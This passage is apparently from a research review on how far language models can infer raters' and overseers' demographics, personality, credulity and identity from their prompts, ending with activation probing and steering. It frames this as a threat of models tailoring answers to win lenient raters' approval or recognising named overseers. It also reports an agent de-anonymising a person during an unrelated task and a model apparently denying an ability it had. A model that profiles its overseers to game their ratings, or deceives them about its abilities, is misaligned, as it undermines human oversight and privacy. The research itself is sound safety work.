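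Accuracy was much lower for some groups than on average. Llama recognised only half of the women, placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right band, and often took Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. Zaman and Garimella read the model's stated reasons and found that it treated technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. Such a model would take a woman who asks about Linux for a man, and more questions about Linux would only strengthen that inference.

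When the model correctly identified a user's gender or country, its answer had typically settled within the first 5% of the user's message history, the smallest portion the researchers tried. That is perhaps fifty messages, since the donors had sent about a thousand each on average. For correct guesses of age, the typical figure was 70%.

Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, asked 15 Japanese subscribers to have GPT-5.2 describe them from their past conversations. They rated about 72% of its inferences in the top two points of a six-point correctness scale. The model often left out demographics, making no inference about gender for six of the fifteen or about age for five. Because the sample was small and participants rated descriptions of themselves, the results are better evidence of which subjects GPT-5.2 avoids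 than of its accuracy.

### One conversation from one rater

A rater's prompt is usually much shorter than any of these histories, and a model in training ordinarily reads one conversation at a time, so the most relevant test uses single conversations by people who were rating. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, 7,481 conversations from PRISM and checked its guesses against the participants' profiles.

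| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Kimi beat the baseline on two of the seven traits. It did very poorly on education, although GPT-3.5 had inferred education well from dating profiles two years earlier. Most of these conversations were, by design, about values or controversial topics, so requests to fix a spreadsheet would presumably reveal less about the user.

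The test probably understates what the best models could do. Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computation and asked for all the traits in one request. Kimi also heavily favored the most common groups, so better calibration might have raised its scores somewhat. Even so, it scored below the baseline on five traits and would need to improve a lot. I would trust this result more than the Reddit figures as a guide to what a model can infer from one rater's conversation.

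GraphProfiler records which posts each guess relies on, which helps explain the gap between long histories and single conversations. For the real Reddit users, a typical guess relied on about 3% of a person's posts. GPT-4o recovered the trait 51.9% of the time when given only those posts, but 7.5% of the time when given the same number of the person's posts chosen at random. That rate is so low for age and sex that the model must usually have given no usable guess. Most of what people write reveals little about their demographics, and a long history helps largely because it is more likely to include the few posts that reveal more.

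Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested much newer models on texts about as short as a typical prompt. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had each answered an exam question about happiness in 37 to 56 words, and the models had to match each answer to its writer. Random guessing would score 33% on average. Claude Fable 5 scored 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%, although their stated confidence was 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with a stated confidence of 67%.

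Lee chose the texts because their styles are not what readers would expect from writers of those ages. The teenager's answer is formal and full of qualifications, and the oldest writer's is a joke about hockey tickets. All the trials reuse these three texts, so the percentages don't measure accuracy on short texts in general. They do show that some recent models can answer correctly despite a misleading style when they have a short list of candidates. The models did far worse without the list. When asked to estimate the teenager's age, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, in 33% of trials, Claude Fable 5 did so in 26%, and the three weakest models never did.

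A model that had learned who usually works as a professional rater might have a similar short list, and would then need very little information from the prompt. For the select workers in Anthropic's published table, always guessing an age of 25 to 44 would be right about 82% of the time.

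## Can models infer personality, beliefs and credulity?

Knowing that a rater rarely checks figures, or already has a firm opinion on the question, would help a model win that rater's approval much more than knowing that the rater is 35. Demographic facts matter here mostly as hints about such habits and opinions, and psychological traits are more closely related to them. Security researchers have proposed that agreeable people are the most susceptible to phishing and conscientious people the least. If something similar holds for rating, a model that could distinguish agreeable raters from conscientious ones could predict which raters are likely to accept an unsupported claim.

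Most of the research is on personality, because psychologists have standard questionnaires for it. Evidence on political and moral beliefs is more indirect, and direct tests of credulity seem to be rare.

### The Big Five, and what r = 0.3 means

The Big Five are openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and careful), extraversion, agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Some studies reverse the last scale and call it emotional stability. People get their scores by rating statements about themselves, in questionnaires that range from ten statements to a hundred or more.

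Researchers usually judge a model's guesses by the correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where xᵢ is the model's score for person i, yᵢ is that person's questionnaire score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. A model that scored everyone exactly one point too low would still have r = 1, because r ignores such shifts. Its square is the share of the variance in people's scores that the best straight-line prediction accounts for, so r = 0.3 explains 9%.

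A correlation of 0.3 gives very little information about one person. Suppose a model places someone one standard deviation above average on agreeableness. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate is that the person is at about the 62nd percentile, with a 95% range from the 6th to the 98th. If the model only had to judge whether people are above or below average, it would be right 60% of the time.

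The same correlation is more useful for ranking many people. Of the people the model ranks in the top tenth, about 22% would belong there, compared with 10% by chance. A correlation of 1 is also not a realistic ceiling, because two questionnaires for the same trait generally correlate at only 0.6 to 0.8, according to Discover's *How Your Facebook Updates Reveal Your Personality*.

### From Facebook posts to chatbot conversations

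Before chatbots, researchers trained profiling models on labelled examples to infer personality, as they did for age and sex. *Automatic personality assessment through social media language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) used the posts and questionnaire scores of 66,732 Facebook users. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports correlations for that study of 0.26 to 0.41, with an average of 0.37.

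Peters and Matz then tried the task zero-shot, giving the models no scored examples. They showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. The correlations averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, and the models reached much of that accuracy after 20 updates, or about 340 words. Later models did not clearly improve on this. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts from 1,214 Italians. Even after averaging both models' scores, they got correlations of only 0.18 to 0.31, though their questionnaire was much shorter.

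Conversations with a chatbot are closer to what raters write. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions, then had GPT-4 score each person's personality from the transcripts. The last column converts each average correlation into the share of people whom GPT-4 would place in the correct half of the scale.

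| The chatbot's instructions | Average r | Variance explained | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly assess the user's Big Five traits | 0.44 | 20% | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 1% | 54% |

Ordinary rating is most like the last row. With about 190 people in each condition, a correlation of 0.12 for a single trait is also hard to distinguish from zero, although several traits passed the researchers' test.

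The results in the first row depend heavily on the questions the chatbot asks. Participants found the covert assessor about as natural and pleasant as the version that was just getting to know them, and they preferred both to the plain assistant on most measures. A chatbot trained on ratings like these might learn to ask more personal questions simply because people enjoy them, which would give it more evidence about their personalities.

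Real chat histories are longer but contain a lot of impersonal text. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort the users into three levels of each trait. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy on extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline, or roughly 48% correct if the baseline was near one in three. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61%, that longer histories gave better results, and that conscientiousness was hard to predict. The team trained RoBERTa on people's questionnaire scores, so the study is better evidence that chats contain traces of personality than that an ordinary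 chatbot can detect them.

*Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues*, a 2025 study of Chinese conversations with chatbots, found that fewer rounds of conversation usually gave better personality assessments.

### When people talk about themselves

Correlations tend to be higher when the text is about the speaker's own life. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 people to spend a minute each day describing the most significant event of their day, including how they had behaved and felt. Six models scored the transcripts for problem traits such as antagonism and disinhibition. The models' averaged scores correlated at 0.42 with people's own daily reports. From only about 120 words, the scores also correlated at 0.28 with how far someone was from their usual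 state that day. A model might therefore be able to detect a rater's bad day from a single message, if the rater wrote about it.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models score the Big Five from diaries and from recordings of people saying whatever came to mind, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. The models' scores matched people's self-reports about as well as ratings by friends and relatives typically do, or better. The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, said that AI often beat friends and family, but acknowledged that the study had not tested this. The study compared the models with benchmarks from other research.

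Even long personal texts do not guarantee accurate inferences, however. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini's zero-shot correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16. Zhu's team suggests that the interviews may have revealed less than free narratives do because they followed set questions. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (2026) similarly notes that diaries, interviews and social media posts invite people to say different things, so a result from one kind of text may not hold for another.

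GPT-4.1 mini did better after training on four fifths of the interviews. On the remaining fifth, its correlations were as high as 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it still could not predict openness. The 0.72 is suspiciously high, about the same as the agreement between two questionnaires. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and each group answered different questions. If the groups also differed in their average scores, part of that correlation could have come from recognising the group. The test set was also small, at about 100 people.

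### Self-image, flattery and stereotype

All these figures measure accuracy against a questionnaire, which records how people see themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of validation "inherently circular". In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short guided conversations with each of 33 participants, and its scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58. With so few people, a correlation of 0.42 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Participants rated both profiles 4 out of 5 for accuracy on average, but people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it is right.

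Short questionnaires are also noisy, which makes a model seem less accurate than it is. Dividing the observed correlation r by √α, where α is the questionnaire's reliability, estimates the correlation with a noise-free version. In the Italian study, the two agreeableness questions had a reliability of only 0.32, so the correction raises the correlation from 0.24 to 0.42. This probably overcorrects, because α tends to underestimate the reliability of two questions chosen to cover a broad trait.

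Peters and Matz also had friends' ratings for 68 of their Facebook users, which offer a partial check. These ratings correlated at 0.30 with the users' own scores and at 0.28 with GPT-4's. On conscientiousness, the models' scores and the friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' own scores. The models may have picked up something real that people do not see in themselves, or the models and friends may have made the same mistake.

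A model that guessed the same agreeable, well-adjusted person every time could not produce a positive correlation. Early tests of ChatGPT found a positive slant on all five traits, but in the larger studies the errors mostly went the other way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated neuroticism in the American-run Facebook study, and the newer models underestimated the same two traits in Italians. People may well rate themselves more favorably on questionnaires than models rate them.

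Stereotypes about sex could explain some of the models' accuracy. In Peters and Matz's sample, women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, but both models greatly exaggerated this difference. They also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, though the self-reports showed no such differences. However, when the researchers removed the average difference between the sexes from the models' scores, the correlations with the self-reports barely changed, so the models were using more than the writer's apparent sex.

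Agreement between models is a stronger reason for suspicion. If two models each correlated at 0.31 with openness and their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at about 0.31 × 0.31, or 0.10. Marengo and colleagues found 0.79. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire raises the expected correlation only to about 0.23. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something the models share besides the self-reported trait, which could be a stereotype or a public image that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

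Models are good at reproducing what people generally think about personality. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) found that ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated with the averaged ratings of human judges at 0.76 to 0.87. These correlations reflect the public figures' reputations, not an ability to infer personality from someone's writing. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that models beat most laypeople and academic experts at predicting which questionnaire answers go together.

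That knowledge lets a model infer a whole profile from a small clue, but the model can exaggerate how closely traits go together. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and asked them to predict the answers to six others. The larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations but exaggerated it by 19% to 39%, after correction for measurement noise. Such a model would predict that a student who reports being lonely is more uniformly unhappy than they are. As Zaman and Garimella observe about demographic guesses, a model exposes people who fit its defaults and misjudges those who don't. A rater who doesn't fit the pattern would therefore get answers tailored to the wrong profile.

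### Political and moral views

A prompt about taxes or abortion may state its author's opinion outright. Inferring someone's politics from a request about something else is harder, and the evidence on that is mostly indirect. Gregory Park told Medical Xpress (2015) that his team's language-based personality scores were consistent with people's self-reported political attitudes. This suggests that a model might infer personality from ordinary posts and then politics from personality, but both links are loose, so the combined inference is weaker than either one alone.

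*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reports that predictions from Facebook Likes were also related to political attitudes. Political attitudes are much easier to infer from Likes than from prose on other subjects, though, since people can like a politician's page. The closest result from raters' own conversations is discouraging, as Kimi did not beat a constant guess on religion in the PRISM test.

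Models can guess at attitudes more specific than party affiliation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send a client's files that night. The paper's system infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. The paper cites work on inferring the Big Five from free-form chats as part of the same privacy risk. In its own study, 18 ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories. They were more often curious than distressed, and some of their discomfort came from inferences they felt misrepresented them. The study measured users' reactions and did not establish how many of the inferences were true.

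### Credulity, expertise and careful checking

None of these personality studies measured whether people catch errors in a model's answers. A direct test would show people answers with planted mistakes, record who approved them, and ask a model to predict the approvals from what each person had written beforehand.

*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared 19,930 messages from 168 users' ChatGPT histories with their answers to a questionnaire about how they relate to other people. Users who scored high on avoiding closeness were less likely to trust ChatGPT, and anxious users depended on it more and engaged with it more emotionally. A model might be able to infer trust from the messages if these habits are visible in them. But the study looked for associations and didn't have a model predict who trusted ChatGPT, and trusting a chatbot isn't quite the same as approving its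 mistakes.

Conscientiousness is a poor proxy for how carefully people check answers, because it is among the harder traits to infer zero-shot and estimating checking indirectly loses most of the information. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at 0.3 with careful checking, and a model's guess correlates at 0.3 with conscientiousness. If the guess carries no other information about checking, it would correlate with checking at 0.09 and explain less than 1% of the variance.

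*On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) found that ChatGPT's stated confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy. A model's own confidence would therefore be a poor guide to when its guesses about personality are safe to rely on.

A model can probably infer a user's expertise in a subject more easily than their personality, because a question often shows what the user doesn't know. Someone who asks what a p-value is will probably miss a subtle statistical error in the reply. This inference is less reliable for raters, because a person paid to test a model may ask a beginner's question about a subject they know well, and someone else may grade the reply.

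## Can a model recognise a particular person or rater from their writing?

A model that recognised a rater could use what it had learned about that person, such as which answers they tend to approve or what they have argued in print, instead of guessing at their age or temper. The difficulty of recognising someone depends on the task. Naming a published author means picking one person out of everyone who has published. Linking two accounts means finding the same person's writing in two places, perhaps without learning who they are. Telling apart the members of a small pool is usually easier than either, and it is the closest to rating work, where a few dozen people may write most of the prompts.

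A model needs more evidence to identify someone when there are more candidates. Ten independent cues as strong as those in the earlier example multiply the odds by 13.8. In a pool of 20 equally prolific raters, that raises the probability of the right person from 5% to 42%, but among 89,000 people it raises it only to about one in 6,500. The evidence needed grows much more slowly than the pool, though. Reaching even odds takes 12 such cues among 20 people and 44 among 89,000, so a text with plenty of cues can identify one person even in a very large pool.

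### Telling apart the members of a small pool

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied crowdworkers whose job resembled a rater's. They used three datasets of questions and sentences that these workers had written for training language software. For each dataset, they trained BERT, a small language model, to identify the writer of a single example as one of the five most prolific workers or as somebody else.

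They scored BERT by F1, which combines precision P (the share of its attributions to a worker that are right) with recall R (the share of that worker's examples that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Dataset | Workers | Share written by the top five | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | about 70% | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | about 53% | 0.8 for the most prolific worker |
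| MNLI | 380 | about 22% | below 0.5 |

Attributing every CommonsenseQA question to the most prolific worker would score only about 0.29 for that worker, so BERT was picking up a good deal from each question. Some of what it picked up may have been subject matter, because the workers wrote from assigned facts or concepts. BERT did much worse on MNLI, even though the most prolific worker there had written nearly 40,000 sentences. MNLI workers wrote each sentence in response to another sentence, which may have left less room for personal habits.

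Models also did better at the task itself when Geva and colleagues added the worker's ID to the input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. In OpenBookQA, the same worker wrote a question and its wrong answers, so the worker's habits could help a model find the right answer. Similarly, when a rater writes a prompt and then picks the better reply, that person's habits affect both the prompt and the choice.

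Models trained on some workers' examples also did worse on examples from other workers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for groups of workers absent from the training data than for random examples. To check whether prolific workers had just written harder questions, the researchers moved a fraction of one worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had needed some exposure to that worker.

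BERT learned from labelled examples of each worker's writing. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) instead gave off-the-shelf models a set of texts and asked which came from the same author. Its hardest test used newspaper columns, where same-author pairs covered different topics and different-author pairs covered the same topic, so topic was a misleading clue. GPT-4-turbo found 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it called matches were correct. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, that works out to 67% accuracy, about the same as GPT-5-mini's on podcast speakers. The other models did worse, and one labelled nearly every pair a match.

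The models did better when they could choose among several texts and use the topic. When GPT-4-turbo was given one machine-learning paper and others by five authors, its first choice shared an author with that paper 70% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing. When Wen and colleagues told it to ignore the topic and focus on style, the figure fell to 53%. There was no such drop with two authors. Each result is based on only ten groups of papers, so the difference may be partly noise. The model could also still see the topic when told to ignore it, so the 53% may not reflect style alone.

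One of their tests used ten papers from each of about 20 authors, roughly as many people as Anthropic's core group of crowdworkers. A search program first narrowed the 200 papers to the 50 most similar. An early version of Kimi then chose correctly half the time and GPT-4-turbo 40% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing from the full set. Research papers carry far more information about their authors than prompts do, but these models were also from 2024.

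A model answering a rater normally has only one conversation in its context, with no other raters' prompts for comparison, so it could recognise a particular rater only if it had learned that person's habits in training. Some raters may have written enough for that. OpenBookQA's most prolific worker wrote about 1,300 questions, and Anthropic's core crowdworkers may have held 1,600 conversations each. But a model in RLHF learns only from the reward, without the worker IDs that BERT learned from.

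### Linking two accounts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had published links to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each user, then asked a model with web access to identify the user. The model correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In the remaining cases it almost always declined to answer.

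They also started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, they found 68% of the accounts when there were 1,000 candidates and 55% when there were 89,000. We would expect such a slow decline if the number of cues needed to identify someone grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Results were much weaker when the two sets of writing had less in common. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films between a large general forum and several smaller ones, and kept only the opinions about particular films. They could link 8.5% of users across the two sets at 90% precision. The figure was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The method relies mainly on what people say rather than how they say it, so the results are poor evidence that people can be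 identified by their style.

The researchers acknowledge that their test subjects were probably easier to identify than most people. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile may never have cared about anonymity, and two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than a person's real-name account and secret alias. They therefore expect recall to be lower for the general public, but argue that the rate of false matches should be similar.

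Even a low rate of false matches can swamp the true ones if few of the people have a match to find. Let π be the share of people who do. If the system finds a fraction R of them, names somebody wrong for a fraction W of them, and names anybody at all for a fraction F of the people without a match, then

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose R is 50% and W and F are both 5%. Precision is 91% when everyone has a match, but 50% when only one person in ten does. A chatbot that tried to name its users would have this problem, because most of them have published little. It could stay precise only by not guessing for nearly all of them. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, a sufficiently selective system could still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision.

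Conversations with an AI can also reveal a person's real name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI interviewer had held with professionals about how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and linked six to particular publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 of the scientists and judged that they had identified nine, with two wrong answers. Nobody has a list of the true names, so both counts depend on the researchers' own checking. The nine are only 7% of the 125 scientists in the collection.

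When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. Few rating tasks require such detail, though a researcher who tests a model on their current work may reveal just as much.

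Models sometimes link anonymous data to a named person when the user has asked for something else. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised file and a file with names, both containing cues about the same person. When asked for a harmless analysis, an agent running Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The file with names made this much easier than recognising a stranger from a prompt.

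Most of these experiments gave the model web search or a list of candidates, and a model answering a rater during training usually has neither. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what someone with access to rating logs could learn about the raters than of what the model could learn from a prompt.

### Naming a published author

A model can name a published author without help if it was trained on enough of that author's work. An early sign came from an informal test of gpt-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training. The model was given a forum comment by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, followed by a prompt for the author's name. It assigned Gwern a probability of about 92%.

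Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on that forum, and few people could plausibly have written a detailed comment about language models. Gwern was also a strong default guess, since the model gave that name a probability of between 2% and 3% even after another researcher's comment on the same page. The result for the other researcher is more informative. The model gave the right name a probability of only about 6%, but that was some 1,100 times the probability it gave the same name after somebody else's comment on the page. The general topic can't explain the difference, because both comments belonged to one discussion.

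The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* made this ability widely known in April 2026. The journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7 and asking who wrote them. From 125 words of a political column, the model named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Claude also identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and part of a fantasy novel, for which it needed about 500 words. Piper had turned off the features that give Claude information about the user, and got the same result for the column on a friend's computer.

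According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude recognised the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel, and from a shorter passage of a eulogy for her mother. A few people with a much smaller online presence also reported that Opus 4.7 could name them.

Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Given messages that one friend had written in a private chat group, it wrongly named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. Piper suggests that friends pick up each other's writing habits.

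A reader of The Argument proposed another explanation. Piper had been giving this test to new models for some time, so Opus 4.7 might have learned that people who ask it to guess an author are often Piper. This would explain why it named Piper when given a friend's messages. It can't explain why the model correctly identified other people, but it may have used a similar shortcut for them. One Finnish writer found that Claude's other guesses were all members of the same online community, often with quite different styles. Another Finn in that community reported that Claude kept attributing their writing to the first writer. Claude may have recognised the community and the nationality, then picked the best-known person who fitted both.

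Claude's explanations don't establish how it identified Piper, because a model can give the right name and then invent a reason for it. Piper found many of the explanations absurd, such as the claim that effective altruists (members of a movement Piper has written about) famously love the film in the review.

### Why Opus 4.8 seemed to lose the ability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, people who repeated their tests found that it refused to guess far more often and was less accurate when it did guess. One writer whom 4.7 could name got no correct answers from 4.8. Another needed four rounds of persuasion to get any names, and the right one was not among the first twenty guesses.

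If the model was trained to be reluctant to identify authors, that would explain the refusals. Opus 4.8 told some users that it could not identify people from their writing and that earlier versions had never really done so either. One user saw Claude reason its way to people very close to the true author, then answer that it had no idea. Anthropic might have discouraged identifying authors to protect privacy, but more general training against made-up answers could have had the same effect.

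A real loss of ability would explain the wrong guesses better. Opus 4.8 had also done worse on at least one unrelated benchmark. But it once named a writer from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it can't have lost the ability completely. Prompts were also unreliable. Even with 4.7, some people had much more success than others at identifying the same author, and a prompt that worked on one version might not have worked on the next.

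In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested later models on thousands of texts, and their results make reluctance and prompting look more important. Claude Fable 5.2's willingness to answer depended heavily on the setting. Given the same 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer to 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but to only 14 through the plain interface for developers.

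More reasoning also improved accuracy, which rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest for accounts only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2. A model that tends not to start, or stops early, could therefore easily look incapable. Neither result is about Opus 4.8 itself, and the informal tests were too few to rule out some loss of ability. Any such loss didn't last into the later Claude models.

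### Results for later models

Desai and colleagues gave each model one text at a time. The models had no web access, samples of anyone's writing or list of candidates. The most useful texts for the question of overseers were 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The organisers never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, did so for 5%.

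The reviewers were machine-learning researchers judging other people's work, so they resemble AI overseers much more than novelists or columnists do. The result probably overstates how recognisable they would be from a prompt. Reviews are usually longer than prompts, and longer texts seem easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Conferences also assign papers to specialists, so a review's subject already narrows down who could have written it.

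Desai's team used 34 recent papers on language processing to try to measure how well a model could identify authors from topic alone. Given five keywords about a paper and asked to name two researchers who worked on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author of 76% of the papers. But abstracts and full texts contain more detail about the research as well as more style, so the test doesn't show that style caused the improvement. In reviews from open-review journals, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest, though a detector had labelled about half of all these reviews as AI-written.

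Topic is a confound in the study of writing style, but it can also reveal who an anonymous overseer is, because researchers tend to ask models about their own research.

Fable 5.2's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more on recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time. That figure would probably be lower in ordinary chatbot traffic, because these texts were all written by people who had published something.

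### Which overseers a model could name

How much a person has published matters most in these results. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right author, both for writers it was more likely to know and for those it was less likely to know.

| Writers | Texts with the right author named |
|---|---|
| Reddit users with no other activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1–50 posts and comments there | 13% |
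| Reddit users with more than 500 | 69% |
| Fiction writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction writers with 1,000–10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| ICML reviewers whose names Fable 5.2 rated as unknown to it | 0% |
| ICML reviewers whose names it rated as very familiar | 76% |

Models recognise senior researchers more often than junior ones. Six people, including some of the paper's authors, gave Desai's team their own old conference reviews. Opus 5.5 recognised the two most senior in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23%. Overseers can roughly estimate how recognisable they are by asking a model about their name, since the familiarity ratings predicted recognition better than post counts did.

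The overseers who are easiest to recognise are therefore researchers, auditors and company staff who have written a lot in public. A model could learn much more from recognising one of them than from guessing their demographics, because it may also have read their opinions on how models should behave. Sometimes a model can identify a person without relying on their prose. In an early run by Desai's team, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it identified a text that the account holder had written. Anyone who supervises a model through such a tool may be giving it their name with every request.

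A model is unlikely to recognise an anonymous contractor who has no public writing, but more likely to recognise one who posts heavily under a pseudonym. Fable 5.2 named the right username for 79% of comments in a Reddit forum for C++ programmers, and a username can lead to years of someone's opinions without revealing their legal name. However, the model could have learned those users' habits from the same forum, and none of these studies tested whether it would recognise the same person from a request to a chatbot.

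A model could most easily name well-known researchers, who write instructions and design tests but mostly don't score its answers. Contractors supply many of the ratings. The two groups overlap when a researcher rates answers during development or a company hires published experts to write and judge prompts. Most contractors are more likely to be recognised as a familiar member of the rater pool than identified by name. For that, a model would need only familiarity with a rater's way of writing and some experience of what that rater approves.

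## Do models form a picture of the user without being asked?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers asked a model about the person who wrote a text. Raters ask about things like spreadsheets and holidays, and a model could answer them without inferring anything about who they are. To find out whether it makes such inferences anyway, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, but its activations depend on what the user has typed.

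### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the list has 5,120 numbers. Call it h. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b).

w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its own learned weight, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the reward formula. To build a probe for sex, researchers run the model on many conversations from users whose sex they know and record h at the same point in each. They adjust w and b, but not the model's own weights, until p is high for women and low for men, then test the probe on conversations they had held back.

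A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The activations have to carry much of the text forward, so if a user has written "my husband", a probe may detect those words even if the model has inferred nothing about the writer. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe of a Llama model with 3 billion weights could tell whether a request was signed with a man's or a woman's name up to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the name had no effect on the model's answers. Wording associated with men or women left a stronger trace in the activations and did affect the answers.

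Steering tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers choose a direction v, often the difference between the average activations for two groups of users, and add it while the model is answering:

h′ = h + αv,

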